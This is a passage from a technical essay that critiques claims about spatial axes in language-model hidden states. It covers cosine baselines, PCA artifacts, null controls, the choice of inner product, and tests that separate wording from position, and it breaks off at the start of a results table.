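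Three components don't automatically explain nearly 100% of the variance in six vectors, and the raw cosines at layer 24 make that figure hard to reach. The sums of squares along the three difference vectors are 1.45, 1.96 and 1.11, for a total of 4.52. If the pairs are perpendicular to one another, the total sum of squares after centering is 5.51, and the three components explain 82% of it. If the midpoints of the three pairs all point the same way, centering removes more of them and the share rises to 94%. The reported figure may come from a different layer, or "nearly" may allow for a gap of several percent. It may also come from a set of four relations, in which case it would be uninformative, because three components always explain all the variance in four centered vectors.

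### The angles between unrelated vectors

To interpret a raw cosine, we need to know what value to expect if the model had no spatial axes. The simplest baseline is a pair of random directions. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, derives their typical cosine. If we rotate the space so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), its cosine with a second unit vector is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/d. This gives the typical cosine of 1/√d mentioned earlier, or 0.018 for the Llama model.

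By this baseline, even the front/behind cosine of −0.11 is six times the typical size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But chance alone would give a right angle between "left" and "above".

There are also theoretical reasons to expect right angles between non-spatial concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) models text as the product of hidden concepts and derives that unrelated concepts should have almost perpendicular vectors, though it adds that the conditions for this can fail in real language models. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the final layer. They also note that earlier claims of perpendicular concepts were weakened when other researchers observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. We would therefore expect cosines near zero whether the three directions were a spatial basis, three unrelated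 pairs of antonyms, or random vectors.

Random directions are the wrong baseline for some ways of extracting axes, such as using the class-minus-rest vector μᵢ − μ_rest, which Tehenan and colleagues take to be roughly proportional to their probe weight. These vectors tend to point away from each other even if the relations have no structure.

Suppose K classes have means that are all equally far apart, so that no class is closer to, or more opposed to, any other. Subtract the overall mean from each to get c₁, …, c_K. These point in the same directions as the class-minus-rest vectors when the classes are equally common. They have the same length r, every pair has the same dot product p, and they sum to zero. Taking the dot product of c₁ with that sum gives

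r² + (K − 1)p = 0, so the cosine p/r² is −1/(K − 1).

Three classes give a cosine of −0.5, or 120 degrees, four give −0.33 and six give −0.2. The three-class case came up in Kopteva's study of posts by AI agents on a social platform. She divided the posts into three groups by age, averaged the text embeddings in each group and subtracted the overall average. The three resulting vectors were about 120 degrees apart. She discounted this pattern because it followed from subtracting the average.

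In the Llama model, above/below and left/right are still more opposed than six unrelated classes would be (a baseline of −0.2), but front/behind is less opposed. Taken at face value, both Qwen3 pairs are less opposed than four unrelated classes would be (a baseline of −0.33).

But the Qwen3 probe weights can't be close to class-minus-rest vectors. Four such vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the cosines of any one with the other three sum to −1. A relation with a cosine of −0.20 to its opposite would then have an average cosine of −0.40 to the two relations in the other pair. It would be more opposed to them than to its own opposite, and PCA would not have found the right pairs. The cosines between pairs must therefore be less negative than this, so the weights contain components that don't cancel in the sum.

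The correct baseline for these probes is probably between 0 and −1/(K − 1), depending on how training starts and when it stops. Tehenan and colleagues don't report a baseline with random vectors or shuffled labels, which would settle the question. Their strongest figure, −0.96 for left/right, is far more negative than either value. Whether the front/behind and Qwen3 figures show any opposition beyond the baseline depends on which baseline is used.

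The two formulas also assume that vectors have no preferred direction, which is often false for embeddings. In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) measured the average cosine between pairs of words in the static embeddings of several transformer models. It was 0.012 in MiniLM, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, but 0.268 in GPT-2 small and 0.415 in BERT. In a space like BERT's, two arbitrary words tend to have a positive cosine, so a cosine of zero would be unusual.

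### Why opposites look alike

The raw cosine between opposites also depends on whether we compare probe weights, hidden states or static word embeddings. Antonyms are similar in most embeddings because they have much in common. "Hot" and "cold", for example, both describe temperature, occur with the same nouns and fit into the same sentences. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, quotes a linguist's definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties except one. An embedding that records hundreds of properties would then give antonyms nearly the same vector.

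Korun tested 231 antonym pairs in the static embeddings of 11 models, after sorting each model's words into 40 clusters of similar vectors. Antonyms in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for antonyms in different clusters. Korun attributes the gap to some antonyms sharing a topic, but some of it comes from the clustering itself, which groups similar vectors together.

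The cosine also doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms. Luisto compared large sets of both in word2vec, GloVe, BERT's static embeddings and two commercial embedding models, and the cosines for the two groups had similar distributions. By this measure, "above" could be about as close to "below" as to "over".

Without a common baseline, the mean hidden states of whole sentences would look even more alike, because the "above" and "below" sentences share their template and all their nouns.

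The template and the nouns don't help a probe tell relations apart, so its weights should mostly leave them out. But the weights may include what "above" and "below" share. To recognize "above" among six relations, a probe can combine a component that separates vertical relations from the rest with one that separates "above" from "below". The first component is the same for both words, including its sign, so it raises their cosine from −1 towards 0, even in a model with a perfect vertical axis.

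This suggests a more favorable reading of the PCA results. If the midpoint of the "above" and "below" vectors is only topic information or noise, removing it is legitimate, and the projection shows an axis that the raw cosine obscures. But PCA removes the midpoint in every case, even when the two vectors are barely related and share no axis.

One could separate noise from content by training each probe twice on different sentences. Let r_above be the cosine between the two resulting vectors for "above", and r_below the same for "below". If the noise in different runs is unrelated, the cosine without noise is approximately

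cos(above, below) / √(r_above × r_below).

For instance, if both values of r were 0.25, a raw cosine of −0.20 would correspond to a cosine of −0.80 between the noise-free vectors. If both values were close to 1, the correction would barely change the cosine, and the noise-free vectors would also be close to perpendicular.

In Llama, noise can hardly account for more than a few percent of the left/right vectors at layer 24, or their cosine would not reach −0.96. All six probes at that layer were trained the same way on the same number of sentences. Noise of similar size in the front/behind vectors would do little to explain their cosine of −0.11. More likely, the probes for "in front of" and "behind" rely on something other than a single axis, such as the different lengths of the two phrases. For Qwen3, where both pairs have weak cosines, noise remains a plausible explanation.

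### A fair test

A fair test would run the whole procedure, including PCA, on data where the answer should be negative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found voxels that appeared to respond to human emotions. The cause was a failure to correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper recommends an equivalent check for neural networks, which is to apply the method to many systems that lack the supposed mechanism and count how often the result is at least as good. With B such trials, the p-value is

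p = (1 + number of trials that match or beat the real result) / (B + 1).

*Shuffled labels.* The standard way to create such trials is to reassign the labels at random. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts, and found a difference of 31.55. It then shuffled the group labels 200 times and repeated the search each time. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

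The comparison is valid because it uses the maximum over all features in both the shuffled and the real data. Anyone who reports the best of several layers for a spatial axis would likewise have to pick the best layer in every shuffled trial.

Two things can be shuffled for spatial relations, and each shuffle tests something different. Shuffling the relation labels across sentences and retraining the probes shows what cosines the training produces when there is nothing to learn. The formulas only place this baseline between 0 and −1/(K − 1), and the shuffle would show where it falls. But this is a weak test, because any probe that learns to recognize the phrases will differ from one that learns nothing.

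The alternative is to keep the trained vectors and shuffle which relations count as opposites. This directly tests whether "above" is more opposed to "below" than to other words. But six relations can form three pairs in only 15 ways, so even a perfect result has a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067. The four relations used for Qwen3 can form two pairs in three ways, so the smallest p-value is 0.33. Adding sentences would not lower these minimums, but a fourth pair of opposites would allow 105 pairings and lower the smallest p-value to just under 0.01.

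*Non-spatial words.* A stricter test would replace the spatial phrases with others in the same template. Pairs such as "heavier than"/"lighter than", "older than"/"newer than", and "cheaper than"/"more expensive than" have clear opposites but don't describe positions. If their probe vectors were as antipodal and perpendicular as the spatial ones, the result would be about antonyms in general. Testing six phrases with no opposites among them would show how much opposition the procedure produces from unrelated classes. These controls matter more than the comparison with random vectors because three unrelated scales could have the same opposition and right angles as a coordinate system.

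*Untrained networks.* *The Dead Salmons* also recommends comparing the trained model with networks that have random weights. It tested this on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, using linear probes on every layer of a trained BERT and of 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes on all layers of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but their results did not differ significantly from those for the random copies at any layer. Random networks mix the information in a sentence without destroying it, so a probe can still find it. In a randomly initialized Llama, the hidden state of "table" would probably still differ between "above" and "below" sentences, but nothing would make these two states more opposed than those for "above" and "left". Any greater opposition in the trained model would therefore be due to training.

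*Held-out data.* Selecting and testing a direction on the same data favors directions that fit that data by chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) avoids this by dividing 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training sparse autoencoders, 20% for selecting features and 20% for testing them. It also uses a random unit direction as one of its controls. For spatial axes, one could choose the principal components using half of the sentences, then project vectors estimated from the other half onto them. This would expose an axis produced by noise but not the effect of PCA described above, because a weak but stable opposition would appear in both halves. The raw cosines therefore still have to be reported with the projected ones.

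Holding out relation words is more informative. Luisto points out that when classifiers are trained to sort word pairs into antonyms and synonyms, the usual data split can put the same word in both a training pair and a test pair. When no word appeared in both sets, the accuracy of a small neural network on word2vec vectors fell from 81% to 65%. Luisto also made control pairs by randomly re-pairing the words from the antonym pairs, which keeps the vocabulary the same but removes the relation between the words.

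Tehenan and colleagues held out nouns but used all of their relation phrases in training. One could instead fix the three components using their six phrases and then project the vectors for four new phrases, "over", "under", "beneath" and "on top of". If one component is a vertical axis, "over" and "on top of" should land near "above", and "under" and "beneath" near "below". If the components only capture differences between the six original phrases, the new ones could land anywhere.

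## Why an angle depends on the chosen inner product

Tehenan and colleagues measured their angles with the ordinary dot product. By this measure, "left" and "above" can be 90 degrees apart in one network and 45 degrees apart in another, even if the two networks give identical outputs for every input.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. Changing "left" to "right" in a sentence adds (1, 0) to it, and changing "below" to "above" adds (0, 1). The next layer reads the horizontal position with the weights (1, 0) and the vertical position with the weights (0, 1).

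We can build a second network in which every hidden state h becomes Ah, where A turns (x, y) into (x + y, y). Changing "left" to "right" still adds (1, 0), but changing "below" to "above" now adds (1, 1), which gives the slanted basis from earlier, with axes 45 degrees apart. To compensate, we use that basis's readout vectors, (1, −1) and (0, 1), as the next layer's weights. A cup at (2, 1) in the first network is at (3, 1) in the second, and the new weights give 3 − 1 = 2 and 1, the same values as before, so everything after this layer is unchanged.

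The same method works for any invertible matrix A. A displacement v becomes Av, a weight vector w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and their dot product w · v stays the same. In the example, the angle between the displacements changed from 90 to 45 degrees, while the angle between the weight vectors changed from 90 to 135 degrees.

Every such change preserves exact opposites, because A(−v) = −Av, and sums, because A(u + v) = Au + Av. It need not preserve right angles or partial opposition. A suitable A can give any two linearly independent vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, so it could change the raw front/behind cosine of −0.11 to −0.96 or +0.96.

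*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. All invertible linear changes preserve the exact dimension of a subspace, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines and the leading principal components. The choice of inner product therefore doesn't affect whether six relation vectors fit exactly into three dimensions, but it can affect which three directions PCA keeps.

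Any three linearly independent axes are perpendicular under some inner product. A researcher who chose the inner product after seeing the axes could always pass the test for right angles, so the choice needs a justification that doesn't come from the axes.

### What limits the freedom in a transformer

The example leaves out several features of real transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and the hidden states are the values of that vector at different points. Any change of coordinates A must therefore apply to the whole stream, including the table of input vectors and everything that each layer reads and writes, and can't be chosen separately for one layer.

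Normalization is more restrictive. A Llama model divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length, before passing it to a layer. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but A turns them into vectors of length 1 and √2. The second network would shrink the "above" vector too much, and its next layer would receive 0.71 where the first network's receives 1. Fixed weights can't correct this, because the error varies between hidden states. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling change all lengths by the same factor, and they all preserve angles.

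This makes the dot product better justified in the residual stream than the two-network example suggests, but it only makes the angles well defined. A network with normalization can still learn axes that aren't perpendicular, along with weights that decode them correctly, so a right angle doesn't necessarily reflect anything about space.

The freedom is greater inside attention, where the model compares tokens through dot products between "query" and "key" vectors computed from the hidden states. Yao and colleagues point out that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those dot products unchanged. Rotary position encodings, which Llama uses, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Cosines among keys or among queries can therefore change while the model still computes the same function. Tehenan and colleagues avoid this problem because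 their vectors come from the residual stream.

The optimizer influences which network training reaches, though not which networks are possible. Adam, a common optimizer, adapts its step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues mention Adam and operations that act on one entry at a time as possible reasons why individual entries of a hidden state might have meaning.

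They tested whether these entries are special in 12 models, including Llama-3.2-3B. In one comparison, they matched each entry in one model to the best-correlated entry in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27, falling to 0.25 when they randomly rotated the coordinates. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. Rotations chosen to maximize the match did better than the original coordinates, so they call the axes only partially canonical. Since a rotation preserves every angle, this result doesn't show whether "left" and "above" should be perpendicular. It does suggest that training is more likely to produce some equivalent networks than others.

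Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about its particular weights, but they want to see the same angles across random seeds and training runs before anyone attributes them to more than a single run.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose an inner product that doesn't depend on the coordinates. They start from the last step of a language model, which gives the next word y after a text x the probability

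P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Here λ(x) is the final vector for the text and γ(y) is the output vector of the word. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, which stay the same if Aγ replaces γ and (A⁻¹)ᵀλ replaces λ. So the objective doesn't determine an inner product, and there is no obvious reason for the ordinary one to reflect meaning.

Their alternative is to require that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call such concepts causally separable. They then assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This narrows the options to a family of inner products, from which they use the simplest:

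⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v, where Σ = Cov(γ).

Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for preferring this inner product to the others in its family.

The formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors (transforming them so they have the same spread in every direction) and then taking the ordinary dot product. This undoes the slant in the earlier example. Suppose the two axes are directions among output vectors and Σ is the identity matrix before the change. After the change, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0, so the axes are perpendicular again.

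Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, and most pairs of separable concepts had a causal inner product near zero. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in this model. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still worked but the dot product didn't. They suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output words. Llama-3.2-3B does too, so the LLaMA-2 result is a weak reason to trust ordinary angles in Llama-3.2-3B.

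None of the 27 concepts is spatial, and the angles that Tehenan and colleagues report are ordinary ones. To apply the method to left–right, one could average γ(right) − γ(left) over capitalized forms and translations to get a vector u. For the vertical axis, one could average γ(above) − γ(below), γ(over) − γ(under) and γ(top) − γ(bottom) to get v. The causal cosine is

uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

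The words cause difficulties because "right" also means "correct", "left" is also the past tense of "leave", and "in front of" is several tokens long, so it has no output vector of its own.

It is also unclear whether the axes are causally separable. The definition requires an output word for each of the four combinations of horizontal and vertical direction, so it is not enough that an object's horizontal and vertical positions can vary independently. Compass directions have such words ("northwest", "northeast", "southwest" and "southeast"), at least in models where each is a single token, but left–right and above–below have no comparable set. The principle therefore makes a clearer prediction about north–south and east–west than about the axes that Tehenan and colleagues studied.

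Park and colleagues derive their inner product for the output step and leave intermediate layers to future work. The covariance of the output vectors may therefore be the wrong one to use for a hidden state at layer 16. The covariance of the hidden states at that layer is a natural substitute, but their derivation doesn't cover it.

### Right angles between nonsense categories

Whitening could produce right angles regardless of what a model has learned. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They start with a vocabulary that has no more words than the model has dimensions, where whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Take six tokens, a to f, and call a, b and c "bleggs". The sum of the blegg vectors is then perpendicular to the difference between a and b, because

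(a + b + c) · (a − b) = 1 − 1 = 0.

This invented hierarchy satisfies the same geometric relations as a real one, such as mammals within animals. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. But the typical cosine between random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, which is just 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

They checked this by rerunning code from a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). When they replaced its categories with five lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", the plots showed similar right angles. Random output vectors from an untrained model also produced similar right angles. Words for joy clustered around zero on an axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative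 values.

Park had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024). He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, but objected that the plot contained no information about the direction for joy. When he estimated that direction, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random vectors. He also pointed to a new baseline with random parent categories. The cosines were near zero for real hierarchies but not for those with random parents, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the original result.

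This is a good answer for nested categories, but left–right and above–below aren't nested. A causal cosine near zero between them would therefore need the same non-spatial controls as an ordinary cosine. Whitening also doesn't remove everything that opposites have in common, since joy and sadness still have a positive cosine afterward.

### Directions that write and directions that read

The slanted network has different vectors for writing "above" into the hidden state and for reading it out, (1, 1) and (0, 1). Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular even when the readout works. A simplified version of their construction uses perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂, …, a* and b*, all of length 1. Give feature i the representation vector aᵢ and the probe vector bᵢ:

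aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*, bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*.

The dot product of bᵢ is 1 with aᵢ and 0 with any other feature's representation vector, so the readout is perfect. Yet aᵢ and bᵢ both have length √10, so their cosine is 1/10 and the angle between them is 84 degrees. The representation vectors of two different features have a cosine of 9/10, so they are 26 degrees apart. Replacing 3 with a larger number moves the first angle closer to 90 degrees and the second closer to 0.

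The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ can point in very different directions only if at least one of them is long. A perfect readout needs aᵢ · bᵢ = 1, so the cosine between them is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. If neither length exceeds γ, the cosine is at least 1/γ², or (1 − ε)/γ² if the readout may be off by ε. If neither length exceeds 1, aᵢ and bᵢ approach the same direction as the error approaches zero, and different features become perpendicular.

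This is a mathematical construction, not a measurement of a trained model. A long probe also amplifies noise in the hidden state, which is one reason to doubt that models come close to the extreme case. The effect can also disappear when we compare opposites. If "above" and "below" are separate features, subtracting their representation vectors cancels the shared part 3a*, and subtracting their probes cancels 3b*, so the two differences are the same vector.

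The distinction matters for Tehenan and colleagues because they tested opposition on probe weights, which are used to read the relation from an embedding, and addition on class means, which show how the relation changes the embedding. Yao and colleagues prove that a rule for converting one kind of vector into the other cannot work in every coordinate system unless it comes with an inner product. They add that two claims about different kinds of objects can both be true without supporting each other. Opposed probe weights are therefore not evidence that the class means are opposed, and additive class means are not evidence that probe weights add.

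A low cosine between a probe weight and a difference of means is also hard to interpret. If we replace A in the example with a matrix that turns (x, y) into (x + 10y, y), the angle between the "above" displacement and its probe grows from 0 to 84 degrees, with no change in what the next layer reads. Normalization rules out this exact conversion in a trained Llama model, but the model could have learned either arrangement during training. The dot product w · v is easier to interpret because it is how much the probe's score rises when "below" becomes "above".

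One can also compare the two kinds of vector consistently. Under the earlier formula for probe weights, w = Σₕ⁻¹v, where Σₕ is the covariance matrix that the classes share,

w₁ᵀ Σₕ w₂ = v₁ᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ v₂.

The angles between probe weights measured with Σₕ therefore equal the angles between mean differences measured with Σₕ⁻¹. Ordinary cosines generally give two different angles, such as the 135 and 45 degrees in the example.

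### Why right angles might be useful

A model that has seen "left and below", "right and below" and "right and above" should also be able to handle "left and above". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues that right angles are necessary for this kind of generalization. The table gives the hidden states for the four combinations in the two networks from earlier, with "left and below" placed at the origin.

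| Combination | Perpendicular axes | Slanted axes |
|---|---|---|
| left, below | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| right, below | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| right, above | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| left, above (held out) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

If we train a linear classifier on the first three rows to separate left from right, using the usual logistic loss, gradient descent approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. In both networks, that boundary is the vertical line x = 0.5. It correctly puts the held-out point (0, 1) on the left but wrongly puts (1, 1) on the right. In the slanted network, the boundary x − y = 0.5 classifies all four points correctly, but gradient descent doesn't converge to it because it lies closer to the training points.

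The theorem generalizes this example to k properties with two values each. The encoder is fixed, so training fits only a linear classifier for each property. After training on any valid subset, the classifiers must correctly classify all 2ᵏ combinations and predict the same probabilities as they would with any other valid subset. A valid subset contains either 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations (just over half) or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single property. Under these conditions, every hidden state is a sum of one vector per property, and the shifts for different properties are perpendicular.

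Requiring equal probabilities and choosing the widest margin together mean that changing one property can't affect the classifier for another, so each weight vector is perpendicular to the other properties' shifts. The widest margin also makes each weight vector parallel to its own property's shift, so the directions for reading and writing a property are the same. The shifts must therefore be perpendicular to each other.

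The argument supports right angles under the ordinary dot product specifically, because gradient descent measures the margin with that product. But its assumptions are strong. Uselis and colleagues call the requirement of identical probabilities an idealization. They also note that the theorem assumes a fixed encoder with classifiers retrained on many datasets, whereas in practice an encoder is trained once on one dataset.

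Their measurements on image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families partly fit the prediction. Sums of one vector per property explained 40 to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the whitened embeddings, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders in which these sums explained more of the variance were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The average cosine between shifts for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one. Despite the high dimension, the shifts were evidently not at right angles by default, and training brought them closer to right angles.

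The properties in these tests included an object's position in the image, but Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture spatial relations between objects. The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to a language model, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and train together with the earlier ones. The later layers could learn to read slanted axes with weights like (1, −1), and the model could then generalize to "left and above" without a right angle between the axes.

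## Whether the directions add up, and whether they encode position or wording

Tehenan and colleagues used compounds such as "diagonally above and to the right" to test whether the directions add up. They compared each compound's vector with the sum of the vectors for its parts, here "above" and "right", in raw space and after PCA. The table gives the cosines between the compound vectors and the sums for layer 24 of the three-billion-parameter Llama model.

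| Relations | Raw cosine | Raw angle | Cosine after PCA | Angle after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions (mean) | 0.395 | 67° | 0.993 | 7° |
| Three dimensions (range) | 0.25 to 0.41 | 76° to 66° | 0.82 to 0.998 | 35° to 4° |

### What the cosines say about addition

The squared cosine between two vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Since 0.395² is 0.156, the sum of "above" and "right" accounts for about 16% of the compound's squared length and leaves 84% unexplained. For the three-dimensional compounds, the corresponding sums leave between 83% and 94% unexplained.

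A cosine of 0.395 is still about 22 times the typical value for random directions in 3,072 dimensions, so the compound clearly has something in common with its parts. But it might have something in common with only one of them. Suppose the vectors a for "above" and r for "right" are perpendicular and have length 1, as does the compound c. Then

cos(c, a + r) = (c · a + c · r) / √2.

A compound identical to "right", with no component along "above", would score 0.71. The reported 0.395 could come from a compound that has a cosine of 0.28 with each part, or 0.56 with one part and 0 with the other.

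The result after PCA shows that both parts contribute about equally to the compound. In a plane where "above" and "right" are perpendicular axes of equal length, their sum lies at 45 degrees to each. The compound's cosine with that sum is 0.993, so the two are within 7 degrees of each other, and the compound's larger coordinate is at most 27% larger than its smaller one.

PCA guaranteed the exact opposites, but it doesn't guarantee this result, at least if Tehenan and colleagues chose the plane using only the four simple relations. A random direction in a plane comes within 7 degrees of a given target about 4% of the time. If the mean covers all four diagonals and their directions were random and independent, it would reach 0.993 about once in 100,000 tries. If opposite diagonals pointed in exactly opposite directions for other reasons, only two of the directions would be free to vary, and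 the mean would reach 0.993 about once in 450 tries. Either way, the planar result is very unlikely to be luck.

The results vary more in three dimensions. There, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so it has a 9% chance of being at least 0.82 and a 0.1% chance of being at least 0.998. A 9% chance is high enough that the weakest compound would not be remarkable by itself.

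In raw space, the compound equals a + r + e, where e is perpendicular to a + r and accounts for the other 84%. A cosine of 0.395 means e is 2.3 times as long as a + r. It may come from the wording, because the compound phrase contains "diagonally" and "and" and is longer than either simple phrase. If the wording adds the same e to all four diagonals, averaging them cancels the spatial parts and leaves e, so we can remove it without PCA. Subtracting that average from each diagonal should then bring the raw cosines close to 1. If they stay near 0.4, most of e is specific to each compound, and the directions don't add up in any strong sense.

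Tehenan and colleagues also tested how embeddings represent the positions of objects, and reported a cosine of 0.97 and a cluster purity of 77.5%. Purity is the share of vectors whose label matches the most common label in their group, when the vectors are grouped without using labels. With four equally common positions, random grouping would give a purity of 25% for large groups and an average of 42% for groups of ten, so 77.5% is well above chance in either case. The cosine is harder to judge because hidden states from sentences with the same template are similar unless a common baseline is subtracted.

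### The same results from a code for words

Each of these test sentences contains its relation word, and the compounds contain both words. A model that only recorded the words in its input could therefore produce much the same results.

Attention gives each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens before it and from the token itself. Ignoring changes in the weights and the nonlinear parts of the network, the hidden state of the last noun would be

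- h(above) = n + w_above
- h(right) = n + w_right
- h(compound) = n + w_above + w_right + w_other

where n stands for the template and nouns, each w is the contribution of a word or phrase, and w_other comes from "diagonally" and "and". After subtracting n, the compound is the sum of its parts plus a remainder. If the remainder is long and mostly outside the PCA plane, we get a low raw cosine and a high one after PCA, as Tehenan and colleagues did.

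Opposite directions for "above" and "below" may not show that a model encodes position. A model that only recorded wording wouldn't automatically make them opposites, but antonyms such as "large" and "small" also define lines in static word embeddings, which don't represent scenes. The non-spatial controls proposed for opposites could also test addition, with "heavier and more expensive than" as the compound. If the directions for "heavier than" and "more expensive than" add up as well as the directions for spatial compounds do, addition isn't evidence of spatial coordinates.

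Holding out objects tests whether a probe's direction works across nouns, but not whether it encodes height or the word "above". A test sentence about a lamp still contains "above" even if no training sentence mentioned a lamp, so either kind of direction would work.

Some results from vision-language models are consistent with the directions encoding wording rather than position. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, none of the vision-language models tested, including CLIP, retained more information about spatial relations than a caption's unordered words provide. A probe could identify the relation from the hidden state of the relation word, which requires only the word's identity, but the signal was much weaker in the vectors that summarize the whole caption.

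Relation words also interfere with one another when they appear only as answer options. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, adding an irrelevant word to the options lowered accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points on a selected set of questions, while adding another spatial word lowered it by 97.8 points. Much of the second drop is probably due to the selection, because these were questions on which an extra spatial option led to errors. But the image and the true relation were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the meaning of the added word.

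### Sentences that separate position from wording

Testing with paraphrases, such as "over" for "above", can rule out that a direction encodes one particular string. It can't rule out that the direction encodes the word's meaning rather than the objects' positions, because synonyms have similar vectors even in static embeddings.

Converses are more useful for distinguishing position from wording. "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup" describe the same scene with opposite relation words. However, the choice of hidden state matters. Tehenan and colleagues used the hidden state of the last noun, which is "table" in the first sentence and "cup" in the second. The relation word therefore changes from "above" to "below", and the last object changes from the lower one to the higher one. The hidden state should change whether it encodes the relation word or the position of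 the last object.

We can separate the two codes by mentioning an object again after the sentence and taking the hidden state there.

| Sentence | Object mentioned again | Relation word | Object's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is above the table. | cup | above | higher |
| The cup is above the table. | table | above | lower |
| The table is below the cup. | cup | below | higher |
| The table is below the cup. | table | below | lower |

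Embeddings that encode wording would group the first two rows together and the last two together, while embeddings that encode position would group the two cup rows together and the two table rows together. The identity of the object could also produce the second grouping, so the dataset should also include sentences with the table above the cup.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* comes close to this test. For questions about the relation between two objects, it subtracted the hidden state of one object's name from that of the other and checked whether the difference, projected onto a location axis, had the correct sign. The signs were mostly correct whether the models received images or only text, including in a language model without vision. On control axes, which were perpendicular to the real ones but otherwise matched to them, accuracy was close to chance.

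This is good evidence against a simple record of which words appear in the description. If the description contributed the same thing to both names, the subtraction would cancel it, so the model must connect each location with the right object. In scenes with three objects, the average vectors for left, middle and right were also in the correct order, as we would expect of a scale. The text results don't show whether the axis represents location or a name's grammatical role in relation to "left of". Comparing converse sentences, such as "A is left of B" and "B is right of A", would distinguish the two, because the roles switch while the locations stay the same.

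Another approach is to test a relation that no sentence states. From "A is to the left of B. C is to the right of B", it follows that A is to the left of C. Swapping "left" and "right" reverses the answer, but both versions contain each of the two words once, so a probe can't distinguish them by word counts alone.

The last control tests the probe, using an idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who proposed control tasks in 2019 in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A version for spatial relations would give the six phrases random coordinates in place of (0, 0, 1) for "above" and so on. If the model has an unrelated vector for each phrase, a linear regression can fit the random coordinates as well as the real ones. If the six vectors lie in a three-dimensional space, it can fit the real coordinates perfectly but only about 60% of the variation in random ones, because six centered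 values can vary in five dimensions. A perfect fit to the real coordinates is therefore evidence of a three-dimensional structure only if the fit to random coordinates is worse.

### When the model has to work out the position

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (March 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of problem in which the answer depends on several sentences. Each kind had 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples in each of three languages. In the relational problems, the model reads 3 to 10 facts such as "C is behind B" and has to locate the last object relative to the first, although no fact connects the two directly. In the orientation problems, it has to track a heading through a series of turns. In the program problems, it has to follow moves, rotations and reflections from a starting point. The models had to choose among four answers without writing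 out any reasoning.

The table shows the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on English problems and the best R² for predicting the correct position or heading from their hidden states.

| Problem | R², Llama-3-8B | R², Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
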